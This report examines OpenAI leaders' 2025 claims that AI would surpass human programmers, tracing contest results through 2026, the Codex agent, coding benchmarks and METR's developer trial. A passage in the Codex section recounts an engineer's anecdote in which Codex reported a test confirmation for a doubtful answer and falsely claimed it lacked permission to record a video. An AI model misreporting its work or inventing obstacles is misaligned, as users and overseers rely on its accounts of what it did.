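# OpenAI leaders' predictions that AI would surpass human programmers

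## What Altman, Weil and Friar said in early 2025

In February and March 2025, three OpenAI executives said publicly that AI would soon be the best programmer in the world, or already was. All three relied on the rankings of OpenAI's models in programming contests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought a model might reach first place by the end of the year. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, said 2025 was the year AI would pass human programmers "forever". Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told an investors' conference that one of the company's models was already first. Whether their predictions came true depends largely on how far success in these contests carries over to programmers' paid work.

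### Contests, ratings and reasoning models

Competitive programming is a sport in which entrants have a few hours to solve a set of precisely stated puzzles. For each puzzle they write a short program, which a server runs against hidden tests with limits on time and memory. The hard part is finding a method that is both correct and fast enough. Nobody has to maintain the program after the contest.

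Software engineering is the whole job of building and maintaining software. It includes deciding what is needed and designing, writing, testing, reviewing and repairing code, usually with other people and over years. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, distinguishes this ability from competitive programming. After the contest results, it reports a second set of tests, including 65 project-style tasks from the company HackerRank. The tasks span many files, as working software does, and lack the sample tests that contestants can use to check a solution before submitting it.

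OpenAI used Codeforces as its benchmark, a contest site where some of the world's best competitive programmers take part in live rounds. Each contestant has a rating that works much like a chess rating. The chance that a contestant rated a finishes ahead of one rated b is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). Equal ratings give even odds, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Contest puzzles suit this method because a computer can mark every attempt. On OpenAI's simulated Codeforces rounds, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, achieved a rating of 808. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, reached 1673, and its successor, o3, reached 2724. On difficult puzzles, o3 often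 wrote both a fast program and a slow but simple one, then compared their outputs to catch mistakes. Longer reasoning uses more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

### Altman in Tokyo

On 3 February 2025 Altman and Weil visited the University of Tokyo to answer questions from its leaders and three dozen students, according to the university's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025). Altman used contest programming to illustrate how quickly reasoning models were improving. He said the first was "a top 1 millionth competitive programmer in the world" and a later one reached the top 10,000. The o3 model, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released, was "the 175th best competitive programmer in the world". He said an internal model now ranked "around 50", and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

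This is the most careful of the three executives' predictions, because it includes a "maybe" and concerns only competitive programmers. It also rests on an internal benchmark that nobody outside the company could check. Altman also described limits that the rankings did not capture. He said there was "a lot of research still to get to" a coding agent, a system that edits files, runs tests and completes a programming task with little guidance. The Decoder, in *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring "new scientific knowledge"*, quoted him as saying that with reinforcement learning a model "doesn't get better at everything". He said the latest model could "program unbelievably well" but was "not so good" at inventing wholly new algorithms.

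### Friar in London

A month later, on 5 March, Friar spoke at a Goldman Sachs technology conference in London. In the bank's published transcript, she shows a slide of o3's benchmark results and gives its contest rank as 175th, the same figure as Altman's. She then says her product team "assures me" that o3-mini is "already the number one competitive coder in the world". In her next sentence she calls it "literally the best coder in the world already", no longer limiting the claim to competitive coding.

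OpenAI's own figures contradict Friar. When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, on 31 January, it reported a Codeforces rating of 2073 for the model at its highest reasoning effort. The safety document issued with the model gave a slightly lower rating, 2036, as Simon Willison noted in *o3-mini-system-card.pdf*. A rating at about that level is strong, near the 96th percentile of active competitors, but thousands of people rank higher. The leaderboard beside a Codeforces discussion, *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings*, shows the top human of the time, who competes as "tourist", at 3856. By the rating formula, o3-mini would finish ahead of him about once in 29,000 contests, and ahead of o3, the model Friar had just ranked 175th, about once in 43.

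Friar may have heard a report about the unreleased model that Altman had put at "around 50" and attributed it to the wrong model. The unreleased model might also have climbed in the intervening month. But Weil, who ran OpenAI's product side, discussed the same rankings on a podcast that March and spoke of first place as still to come in 2025. Nothing the company published supports Friar's claim that a model was "already" first.

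In the same talk, Friar also announced an "agentic software engineer", a product that would do a human engineer's tasks from start to finish. This is a much larger claim than a contest rank.

### Weil on the *Overpowered* podcast

Weil made the best-known of the predictions on *Overpowered*, a YouTube show hosted by the entrepreneur Varun Mayya and the comedian Tanmay Bhat. Business Today printed long extracts on 16 March in *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025). Weil said that the preview version of o1 had ranked about millionth among competitive programmers, that o1 itself was in the top thousand, and that o3 was 175th. He said the successors that OpenAI was starting to train were "already better". He concluded that 2025 would be the year in which AI overtook people, "at least by competitive coding benchmarks".

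A moment later, Weil dropped the qualifier and said, "This is the year that AI gets better than humans at programming forever". He added that there was "no going back".

Weil said computers had passed humans at multiplication 70 years earlier and at chess 15 years earlier. (The chess date is loose, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.) People never caught up at either, and that is the sense of "forever". The analogy is reasonable for contest programming, where the rules are fixed and a computer can mark the answer. It fits software engineering less well, because much of an engineer's work is finding out what the program ought to do, which no hidden test can settle. Weil partly conceded this, saying that "understanding what problems to solve" would still matter and that people would increasingly act as managers of "AI employees" that did the basic work. But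 he was plainly no longer talking about contests when he argued that passing humans at software mattered far more than passing them at chess, "because with software, you can create anything you want".

The three executives gave slightly different ranks, as the table shows. It pairs the models Altman left unnamed in Tokyo with the ones Weil named, and adds the ratings OpenAI published.

| Model | Altman, 3 February | Friar, 5 March | Weil, March | Published Codeforces rating |
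|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | about 1,000,000th | no rank given | about 1,000,000th | 1258 (62nd percentile) |
| o1 | top 10,000 | no rank given | top 1,000 | 1673 (89th percentile) |
| o3-mini, high effort | no rank given | 1st | no rank given | 2073 |
| o3 | 175th | 175th | 175th | 2724 (99.8th percentile) |
| Unreleased model | around 50th | no rank given | "already better" than o3 | none |

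If a place in the top 200 corresponds to the 99.8th percentile, Codeforces had roughly 100,000 active competitors. The 89th percentile is then a rank of about 11,000, which fits Altman's figure for o1 but not Weil's. A list of that size has no millionth place. That number probably comes from Weil's comparison with the 30 to 40 million programmers in the world, among whom he called it the "top 2-3%". The move from a millionth to 175th therefore seems to mix two populations, all programmers at the bottom and active contestants at the top, which makes the early progress look faster than the ratings do. The later progress was real, since a rise from 1673 to 2724 is very large on this scale, but the researchers who reported it also wrote that the very best human competitors "remain much stronger than o3".

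### The "99%" of code

Mayya brought up the forecast that AI would write 99% of code, which reports of the podcast also credit to Weil. According to *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* in Outlook Business, Mayya asked when coding would realistically be automated, and cited OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for the idea that 99% of it would be automated by 2027. Weil replied, "I would be surprised if it's 2027. I think it's going to be sooner."

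He accepted the premise and did not dispute the percentage, but he predicted an earlier date because he thought good code takes reasoning and reasoning models were improving. He gave no percentage or year of his own, and "sooner" than 2027 could mean any date up to the end of 2026.

Later that month, the analyst Ben Thompson attributed a similar forecast with a shorter deadline to Weil. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, Thompson told Altman that Weil and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had both forecast the automation of "99% of code authorship" by about the end of the year. Thompson hedged with an "I think", and Altman answered without correcting him. Amodei had made a similar prediction, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Thompson's version seems to combine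 Amodei's timetable, Mayya's percentage and Weil's name.

The podcast's own publicity may have contributed to the confusion. Its title, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *OpenAI CPO Reveals Coding Will Be Automated THIS YEAR*, combines Weil's answer about automation with his separate remark about contests. According to the podcast's description, he predicted that coding would be "fully automated" in 2025. In the extracts that the two business outlets printed, he gives that date only for AI surpassing humans.

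### How "competitive" dropped out

Press coverage also dropped the word "competitive", as Friar and Weil had. Outlook Business referred to "human coders" in its headline, though its first sentence mentioned "competitive coding benchmarks". Business Today wrote in its headline that AI would surpass "human coders 'forever'". DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology paper, reported that AI's coding capabilities would overtake those of human coders in 2025. The digest News Minimalist used the headline *AI to surpass humans in coding by 2025* but correctly wrote "competitive coding" in its summary.

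Summaries also distorted Altman's more guarded remarks. In *OpenAI's Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*, 21CTO turned the model's contest rank of "around 50" into a place in the global top 50 for "programming ability", and Altman's "maybe" into an expectation that the model would be first by the end of the year. Readers of such summaries alone would have thought that OpenAI had promised to outdo the whole profession within ten months. Altman had not said that, but Weil had come close in one of several sentences, so the headline writers had to add little.

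### Four claims to test

Four different predictions are tangled together in these statements, and any of them could come true without the others.

Altman predicted that AI would take first place in programming contests by the end of 2025, and so did Weil in the narrower version of his prediction. This comes true if an AI system finishes ahead of the strongest human contestants with the same puzzles, time limit and hidden tests. A single win would satisfy the everyday meaning of "number one", but a rating above the best human's, earned over many rounds, would be better evidence because OpenAI used ratings to measure the earlier ranks. Weil said "forever", so his prediction also requires the lead to last.

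Friar described an autonomous software engineer, an agent that could take a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) "that you would give to any other engineer" and build it, then test and document the result. The fair test is how often, in ordinary work on large, unfamiliar codebases, the agent can turn a loosely worded request into a change that the project's maintainers accept, without an engineer stepping in. Demonstrations on chosen tasks would not be enough. Friar said only that the product was coming, and Altman told Thompson the same month that agentic coding was something "no one's doing for real yet".

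AI would write "most" code if it wrote more than half, but Mayya's version of the prediction requires 99% before 2027. Either measure should count only code that teams accept and keep, because a model can generate any amount of code that nobody uses. It should also cover the whole industry, since AI companies are probably the heaviest users of their own tools. A high share would not show that engineers had become unnecessary, because they may still have specified and reviewed every line.

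None of the three predicted outright in early 2025 that fewer engineers would be needed. Altman came nearest, telling Thompson that "at some point" there might be less need for software engineers, while Weil expected AI to complement people's jobs. The prediction would come true if employers got the same software or more from fewer engineers because of AI. A fall in hiring is weak evidence by itself, because high interest rates or a correction after over-hiring would also cause one. Cheaper software could also increase demand for software and for people who know how to build it.

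## Contest results: when AI reached first place

The rank of 175th that Altman, Friar and Weil quoted for o3 came from simulated contests. OpenAI's researchers replayed old Codeforces rounds with the model as an extra entrant and worked out where it would have finished. In live contests, the company's systems finished in the middle of the field in 2024 and outscored every university team in September 2025. In July 2026, one of them beat some of the world's best individual programmers.

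### The simulation behind o3's rank

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes a test of o3 on 12 rounds from the top division of Codeforces, held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the end of o3's training data. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function ranked them and selected ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the full set of tests. Human contestants compete under slightly harder conditions, because during a round they see only the results of preliminary tests.

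Codeforces also rewards speed, which favours a model that can attempt every problem at once. To offset this, the researchers gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. They wrote that o3 would have earned a higher rating with its real timings on a large enough cluster. They calculated o3's place in each round and estimated the rating that best fit all 12 places.

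In the paper, o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for the International Olympiad in Informatics, ranks between o1 and o3. Its rating of 2214 is 510 points below o3's. Under the Codeforces rating formula, that gap gives o1-ioi a 1/(1 + 10^(510/400)), or about 5%, chance of finishing ahead of o3.

Part of o1-ioi's rating came from how its developers selected programs to submit. The model alone reached 1807. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests raised that to 2092, and the full hand-designed selection procedure added the rest. For o3, the researchers dropped the hand-designed procedure but still relied on many attempts and a learned scorer.

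The scorer helped o3 solve problem 1951G, a very hard one with a difficulty rating of 3100. Only 34 of o3's 1,162 programs for it were correct, so ten picked at random would include a correct one about 26% of the time (1 − (1 − 34/1162)^10 ≈ 0.26). The scorer ranked a correct program first, so o3 solved the problem without a failed submission.

Across all 12 rounds, the scorer mattered less than that case suggests. The paper's results for each problem show that o3 solved 73 of 102. Ten of its programs picked at random for each problem would be expected to solve about 62, so the model accounted for most of the result and the scorer added roughly 11 problems. For 23 of the 29 problems o3 failed, none of its programs was correct, so no scorer could have helped. The strongest people solved more than 85% of the problems in the rounds they entered, compared with about 72% for o3.

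OpenAI published no such account of the internal model that Altman ranked "around 50".

### Live contests in 2024 and 2025

The live contests differ in format. The International Olympiad in Informatics is an individual contest for secondary-school students, with six problems over two days and partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem. The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are for university teams of three who share one computer. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to its two annual finals. The algorithm final resembles Codeforces, with puzzles that have exact answers. In the heuristic final, contestants spend many hours improving their score on a task that has no perfect solution.

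| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2024 | OpenAI | 213 of 600 points | over 360 (gold) |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 1st |
| Olympiad, August 2025 | OpenAI | 6th | 1st |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
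| Olympiad, August 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 |

At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI's researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal line. Under the original limit, it had often written a good program but failed to choose it for submission. After the contest, a version of o3 scored 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit.

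In July 2025 an OpenAI model entered AtCoder's heuristic final and led for most of the ten-hour contest. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as "Psyho", overtook it and won narrowly. The model finished second, ahead of 11 other people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's 2025 models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm final.

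The following month an OpenAI system entered the online track of the Olympiad. Under the students' time limit and cap of 50 submissions, it finished behind only five of 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). This time OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models, including the one that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and trained none specially for the contest.

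At the ICPC World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won the human contest with 11, and the next two teams solved ten, according to standings archived by the contest-results site CPHOF. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), the system received the same PDF of problems as the human teams, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. GPT-5, already publicly available, produced correct answers to 11 problems. An unreleased model solved the last one and chose what to submit throughout. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind's Gemini system solved ten problems, including one that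 no human team solved.

### Live contests in 2026

AtCoder's 2026 finals settled whether AI could beat individual human contestants. OpenAI's system won the heuristic final easily, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he said this was hard to predict.

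The algorithm final came the next day and lasted seven hours. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the runner-up 4,300. The system, which had no internet access, solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. After two hours it had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it needed about three hours to solve one of them. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the livestream that these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. On earlier contests the system had usually finished everything within an hour. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, plus a small amount of software for using more test-time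 compute.

In August the chipmaker NVIDIA ran its own system on the 2026 Olympiad problems while the contest was under way in Tashkent. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 points out of 600. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) also reports. The researchers know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant on an Olympiad problem set.

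NVIDIA's system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs per problem, grouped similar ones together, submitted one from each of ten groups and used the scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated and submitted the ten that looked best. This came to 50 submissions, the same limit the students had. After the contest, the researchers ran a simpler version of the system five times, and it scored between 495.0 and 545.8. The average was above Xu's score, but the lowest run was slightly below it, so the lead was too small to guarantee a win every time.

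The Olympiad's organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Readers therefore have to rely on NVIDIA's own claim that the run followed the rules, whereas at the ICPC an official judge marked OpenAI's submissions.

There is no 2026 ICPC result yet. ICPC had scheduled the finals in Dubai for November 2026, but its site now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

### Did AI reach first place by the end of 2025?

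In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved more problems than any human team at the ICPC World Finals, under the same five-hour limit and with an official judge. It was fair to call AI "number one" in that contest. If one win is enough to fulfill the prediction, it came true almost four months before its deadline at the end of 2025.

Altman was talking about a ranking of individuals, however, and most of the people at the top of that ranking do not compete in the ICPC. People still won the individual contests of 2025. Psyho's win is weaker evidence than it looks, because a heuristic final tests different skills from the Codeforces puzzles behind OpenAI's ranks. The Olympiad, where five students beat the system, is more relevant, and so is the system's absence from AtCoder's algorithm final, which had an even stronger field.

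Minaiev said in July 2026 that six months earlier, around the turn of the year, OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the problems in that year's algorithm final. This does not prove that it would have lost, since the human finalists also found the problems very hard and two solutions might have been enough to place well. But Minaiev had inside knowledge of the system and no obvious reason to understate its earlier ability, and his description suggests that it was not then the best competitive programmer in the world.

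Altman's "maybe" prediction therefore came true on time for a team contest and about half a year late for individual contests. That is a small miss for a forecast made in February 2025, when OpenAI's best published model ranked 175th. None of these live results is a Codeforces rating earned over many rounds, which would best match the ranks he quoted. But winning by 8,300 to 4,300 against such a strong field leaves little doubt that the AI was stronger by July 2026.

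It is too early to confirm Weil's prediction that AI would surpass human programmers "forever". The evidence so far favours it, because a second company's AI outscored the best human at a different contest a month after OpenAI's AtCoder wins. Understanding AI wrote that people had probably had their last realistic chance of winning a contest against the top systems.

### Objections to the contest conditions

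The most common complaint is about hardware. An ICPC team shares one computer, while OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power its contest systems used. The reply is that the systems won under the rules as written, which limit time and submissions but not data centre size. That is a good answer to the question of who came first, but it doesn't show what the same performance would cost.

The difference remained in 2026, but its scale became clearer. NVIDIA disclosed that its run used up to 760 of its GB300 processors, and Ficek and colleagues themselves warn against treating the score as an equal-resource comparison with the students. OpenAI gave no such figure for AtCoder. Minaiev's description suggests that the underlying model was close to one that customers could soon use, but they could not normally run it at that scale.

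A related objection is that these systems make hundreds of attempts where a person makes one or two. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, the general version of NVIDIA's larger model scored 304 with a single program per problem, well below the gold-medal line of 438. With five rounds of attempts and feedback, it scored 502. Much of the apparent skill in the final score therefore comes from search. However, human contestants also write and discard drafts, and the system submitted no more programs to the contest judge than a student may. It had to sort good programs from bad ones largely by itself, which is a large part of what o1-ioi failed to do in 2024. The 2026 results show that the method works but do not resolve the objection. The method remains very different from how a person solves a problem.

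OpenAI also sponsored the 2026 AtCoder finals, which gave it a commercial interest in the event where it had its clearest wins. The public details do not point to favourable treatment. The organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, and they offered 600,000 yen to any finalist who beat the AI and took first place. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model the year before, followed the algorithm final live and publicly described the heuristic result as a demolition. NVIDIA's Olympiad score comes from a contest with no such sponsorship and adds some support, although NVIDIA reported the score itself.

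The best-supported objection in 2025 was that models did well on medium problems but failed on the hardest. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published that June with the help of Olympiad medallists, the best model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones when it had a single attempt and no tools. On AetherCode, a collection of olympiad and university contest problems released two months later, the best model at the time solved only about a third on the first attempt.

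Those scores are compatible with the medals of the same summer, because a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problems, and a system with hundreds of attempts will do better than a model with one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports both kinds of result for a small NVIDIA model. With many attempts, the model passed the gold-medal line on the 2025 Olympiad problems by less than one point and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. It solved 0.7% of the hardest tier of problems from early 2025, or 2.2% with tools, and none of the hardest tier from the next quarter.

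By the summer of 2026, larger models had closed much of this gap. Ficek and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on LiveCodeBench Pro and found that it solved 83.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Easier problems may account for most of that overall figure. The AtCoder algorithm final is better evidence on the hardest problems, because its problems were new and OpenAI's system solved two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. With enough computing power and several hours, at least one system could by then solve problems at the level where models had scored zero a year earlier.

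## Codex and the claim of an autonomous software engineer

In early 2025, OpenAI's executives were quoting contest ranks and promising an AI that could do a software engineer's job. Codex, which followed in May, did much less at first. Coding agents have since become far more capable, but researchers have struggled to measure how much the agents help experienced engineers, partly because many engineers no longer agree to work without them.

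### What Altman and Friar promised

On 9 February 2025, Altman (2025) published the essay "Three Observations" on his blog. He asked readers to imagine an agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, "for tasks up to a couple of days long". It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He compared it to a fairly junior colleague, then asked readers to imagine a thousand or a million such agents.

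Those two ideas are in tension, because a million junior engineers who need lots of supervision would also need many supervisors. The value of such an agent therefore depends heavily on how much checking its work requires. Altman gave no date beyond "eventually".

Friar did not mention supervision when she announced the product in London that March. She called it A-SWE, short for "agentic software engineer", which Goldman Sachs transcribed as "A Suite". She said that existing tools such as Copilot augmented the engineers a company already had, while A-SWE would itself be an engineer, able to build an app and then test and document it. She told the investors that OpenAI was not "selling ahead" and had three agents "working today", but she described the third, A-SWE, as "coming".

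Altman was more candid about the delay. In the Stratechery interview, he told Ben Thompson that nobody was yet doing agentic coding "for real". Thompson asked whether the product or the model was holding it back. Altman replied, "Model problem," and added that OpenAI needed "a little longer". By Altman's account, the AI that Friar was describing to investors was not yet good enough to do the job.

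### How Codex handled a task

OpenAI launched Codex on 16 May 2025 as a research preview for some paying customers. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real coding tasks. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* traces the product back to A-SWE, whose first version ran in a programmer's terminal under the name "10X".

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the example of an error in a command called /diff, which failed on special characters. To have Codex fix a bug like this, an engineer types a description and clicks "Code". Codex opens an isolated computing environment in the cloud, called a container, that holds a copy of the project's code and the other software the project needs. At launch, Codex had no internet access while it worked, but OpenAI made access optional in June.

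Inside the container, Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md, where the team can explain how the code is organised and which commands run its tests. It then edits the relevant files and runs the tests, revising the code until the tests pass or it stops without success. It saves the change in the container and writes a summary with links to the terminal logs and test results. In the /diff example, the engineer can open the log showing that the test for file names in quotation marks passed. The engineer can then ask for revisions, copy the change to their own machine or open a pull request for colleagues to review.

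Codex usually took between 1 and 30 minutes to complete a task. This does not compare directly with Altman's "couple of days", which seems to mean the time a person would need. The kind of work Codex did is a better basis for comparison. OpenAI wrote that its own engineers mostly used it for "repetitive, well-scoped tasks" such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests. Users could not redirect the agent while it worked, and OpenAI told them it was "essential" to review all its code by hand before using it.

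Codex did part of what Friar had promised, since it ran tests and could draft documentation. But it covered only part of an engineer's job, as its product lead, Alexander Embiricos, acknowledged in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast recorded after the launch. He listed the stages of the work: deciding what to build, designing it, planning, writing the code, testing, deploying and maintaining it. He said Codex was great at the loop of writing and testing. He also recalled, without being sure of the figure, that engineers spend 35% of their time coding. If that is about right, even an agent that coded perfectly would have left most of the job to people.

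### Brockman's forecast and what agents can do now

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "by the end of 2025", software engineering is "going to look fundamentally different", as McKay reported in *Meet Codex*. In September he said that the company had started the year with the goal of building an agentic software engineer by the end of it, and that part of the work had been "figuring out exactly what that means". It would be hard to show that OpenAI had missed this goal, because the company was still defining it, and "fundamentally different" is almost as vague.

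Still, Codex improved quickly. That September OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model trained to build whole projects, restructure large bodies of code and review other people's changes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the model had worked for up to seven hours on complex restructuring tasks inside the company. By then engineers could use Codex in a terminal, a code editor or the cloud, or have it review pull requests. OpenAI built the reviewing tool because its teams were producing more code than people could comfortably check, the supervision problem Altman had raised in his essay.

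Some experienced programmers agree with Brockman about the date. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, calls November 2025 an important point in AI-assisted programming. It mainly credits OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, whose Opus 4.5 model came out that month and worked especially well with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The entry quotes Simon Willison on models crossing "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. This evidence is practitioners' testimony rather than measurement, but it suggests that Brockman's forecast came roughly true.

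As of December 2026, the leading coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. This is close to what Altman wrote less than two years earlier.

The supervision he expected is still necessary. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, an engineer recounts asking Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change from outside the possible dates, then one or two others that were also plainly wrong. It then settled on a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. When the engineer asked for a video of the bug in the full system, Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission to make one. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in a system whose users are expected to rely on evidence the agent has gathered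 about its own work.

### Why contest puzzles differ from the job

An AI could outperform every human in programming contests and still be a poor engineer, because requests at work, unlike contest puzzles, seldom spell out everything a solution must do or come with a complete set of tests. A customer who asks for a faster search page may not know what makes it slow, so the engineer has to find out, decide what to sacrifice for speed and avoid breaking features that nobody mentioned.

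Willison made a version of this objection to NPR, in a report that Michigan Public (2025) carried. He said an engineer's job is "not to type code into a computer" but "to deliver systems that solve problems". He was answering technology executives in general, not Altman, Weil or Friar in particular. He also thought it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code, so his argument does not depend on AI being bad at coding.

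In a conversation with Thompson, Altman defined an agent as something that could do "a real chunk of work" on its own. Thompson said that this would be enough to replace an employee. Altman asked what would follow if the agent was good at only some kinds of task, and added that "some employees are like that too". That is a fair defence of a useful product, but Altman was conceding that such an agent would not do the whole job. Thompson replied that the real change would come when he could give an AI a goal and leave it to work out the steps. He said that models at the time still needed a person to guide them "to a significant extent".

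OpenAI's own Codex team largely accepted the objection. Hanson Wang, one of the researchers who trained codex-1, said on the Sequoia podcast that the company's reasoning models had done well in contests but were not "that good at producing mergeable code", or code that a team would accept. Embiricos compared the models to a precocious competitive programmer just out of college. He likened the extra training to the first three years in a job, when a programmer learns to match a team's style, test properly and explain changes to colleagues. The team also found that users often could not fully specify a long task at the start, so it saw a need for agents that propose a plan and wait for approval.

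OpenAI counters that better reasoning helps with every kind of programming. Weil said that good code takes reasoning and that reasoning models were improving. In his Latent Space interview, Brockman pointed out that OpenAI's mathematics Olympiad models also earned a gold-medal score in informatics. But both contests have exact problems and definite answers, so this success is weak evidence of skill in ordinary engineering.

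### Benchmarks of real coding tasks

The OpenAI researchers who measured o3's contest rating also tested their models on two sets of tasks closer to paid work, HackerRank Astra (the 65 project-style tasks mentioned earlier) and SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request along with the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it has not seen.

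| Model | Codeforces rating | Astra tasks solved on first attempt | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 50.9% | 33.2% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 60.9% | 41.3% |
| o1 | 1673 | 63.9% | 48.9% |
| o3 | 2724 | not reported | 71.7% |

The scores rise together, as they should if OpenAI's argument is right, but not at the same pace. Between o1-preview and o1, the contest rating rose by 415 points, enough to make o1 about an eleven-to-one favorite over o1-preview, while the Astra score rose by three percentage points. The figures also cannot show why the models improved, because each new model had more training of several kinds. Some of the progress on real tasks may have come from practice on similar tasks rather than from skill at puzzles.

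OpenAI published a harder test, SWE-Lancer, in February 2025. It consists of more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. On the public part of the benchmark, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs. When the task was to choose the best of several proposals, as a manager would, it chose correctly 44.9% of the time. When the executives made their predictions, the best models OpenAI had tested still could not do most of this work.

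Scores rose quickly after that, but they became harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, using only the 477 tasks that ran on its systems. A month later, it reported that GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5% on all 500. These results do not show which model was better, because GPT-5 could have scored anywhere from about 71% to 76% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23 tasks.

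In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its leading models. Its researchers had audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required details that the task description never mentioned. The researchers also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public. The scores are hard to correct because flawed tests lower them while memorised fixes raise them.

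Models have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, which is strong evidence that they can do well-defined programming tasks. But a benchmark needs a definite way to mark each answer, so it tends to leave out the part of the job that the objection is about. A project's maintainers might still reject code that passes a benchmark's tests.

### METR's experiments with experienced developers

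Another approach is to watch engineers do their normal work with and without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

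Each developer listed tasks that the project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, developers could not split a job into smaller pieces afterwards to make AI look more productive. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including changes that reviewers asked for.

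The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

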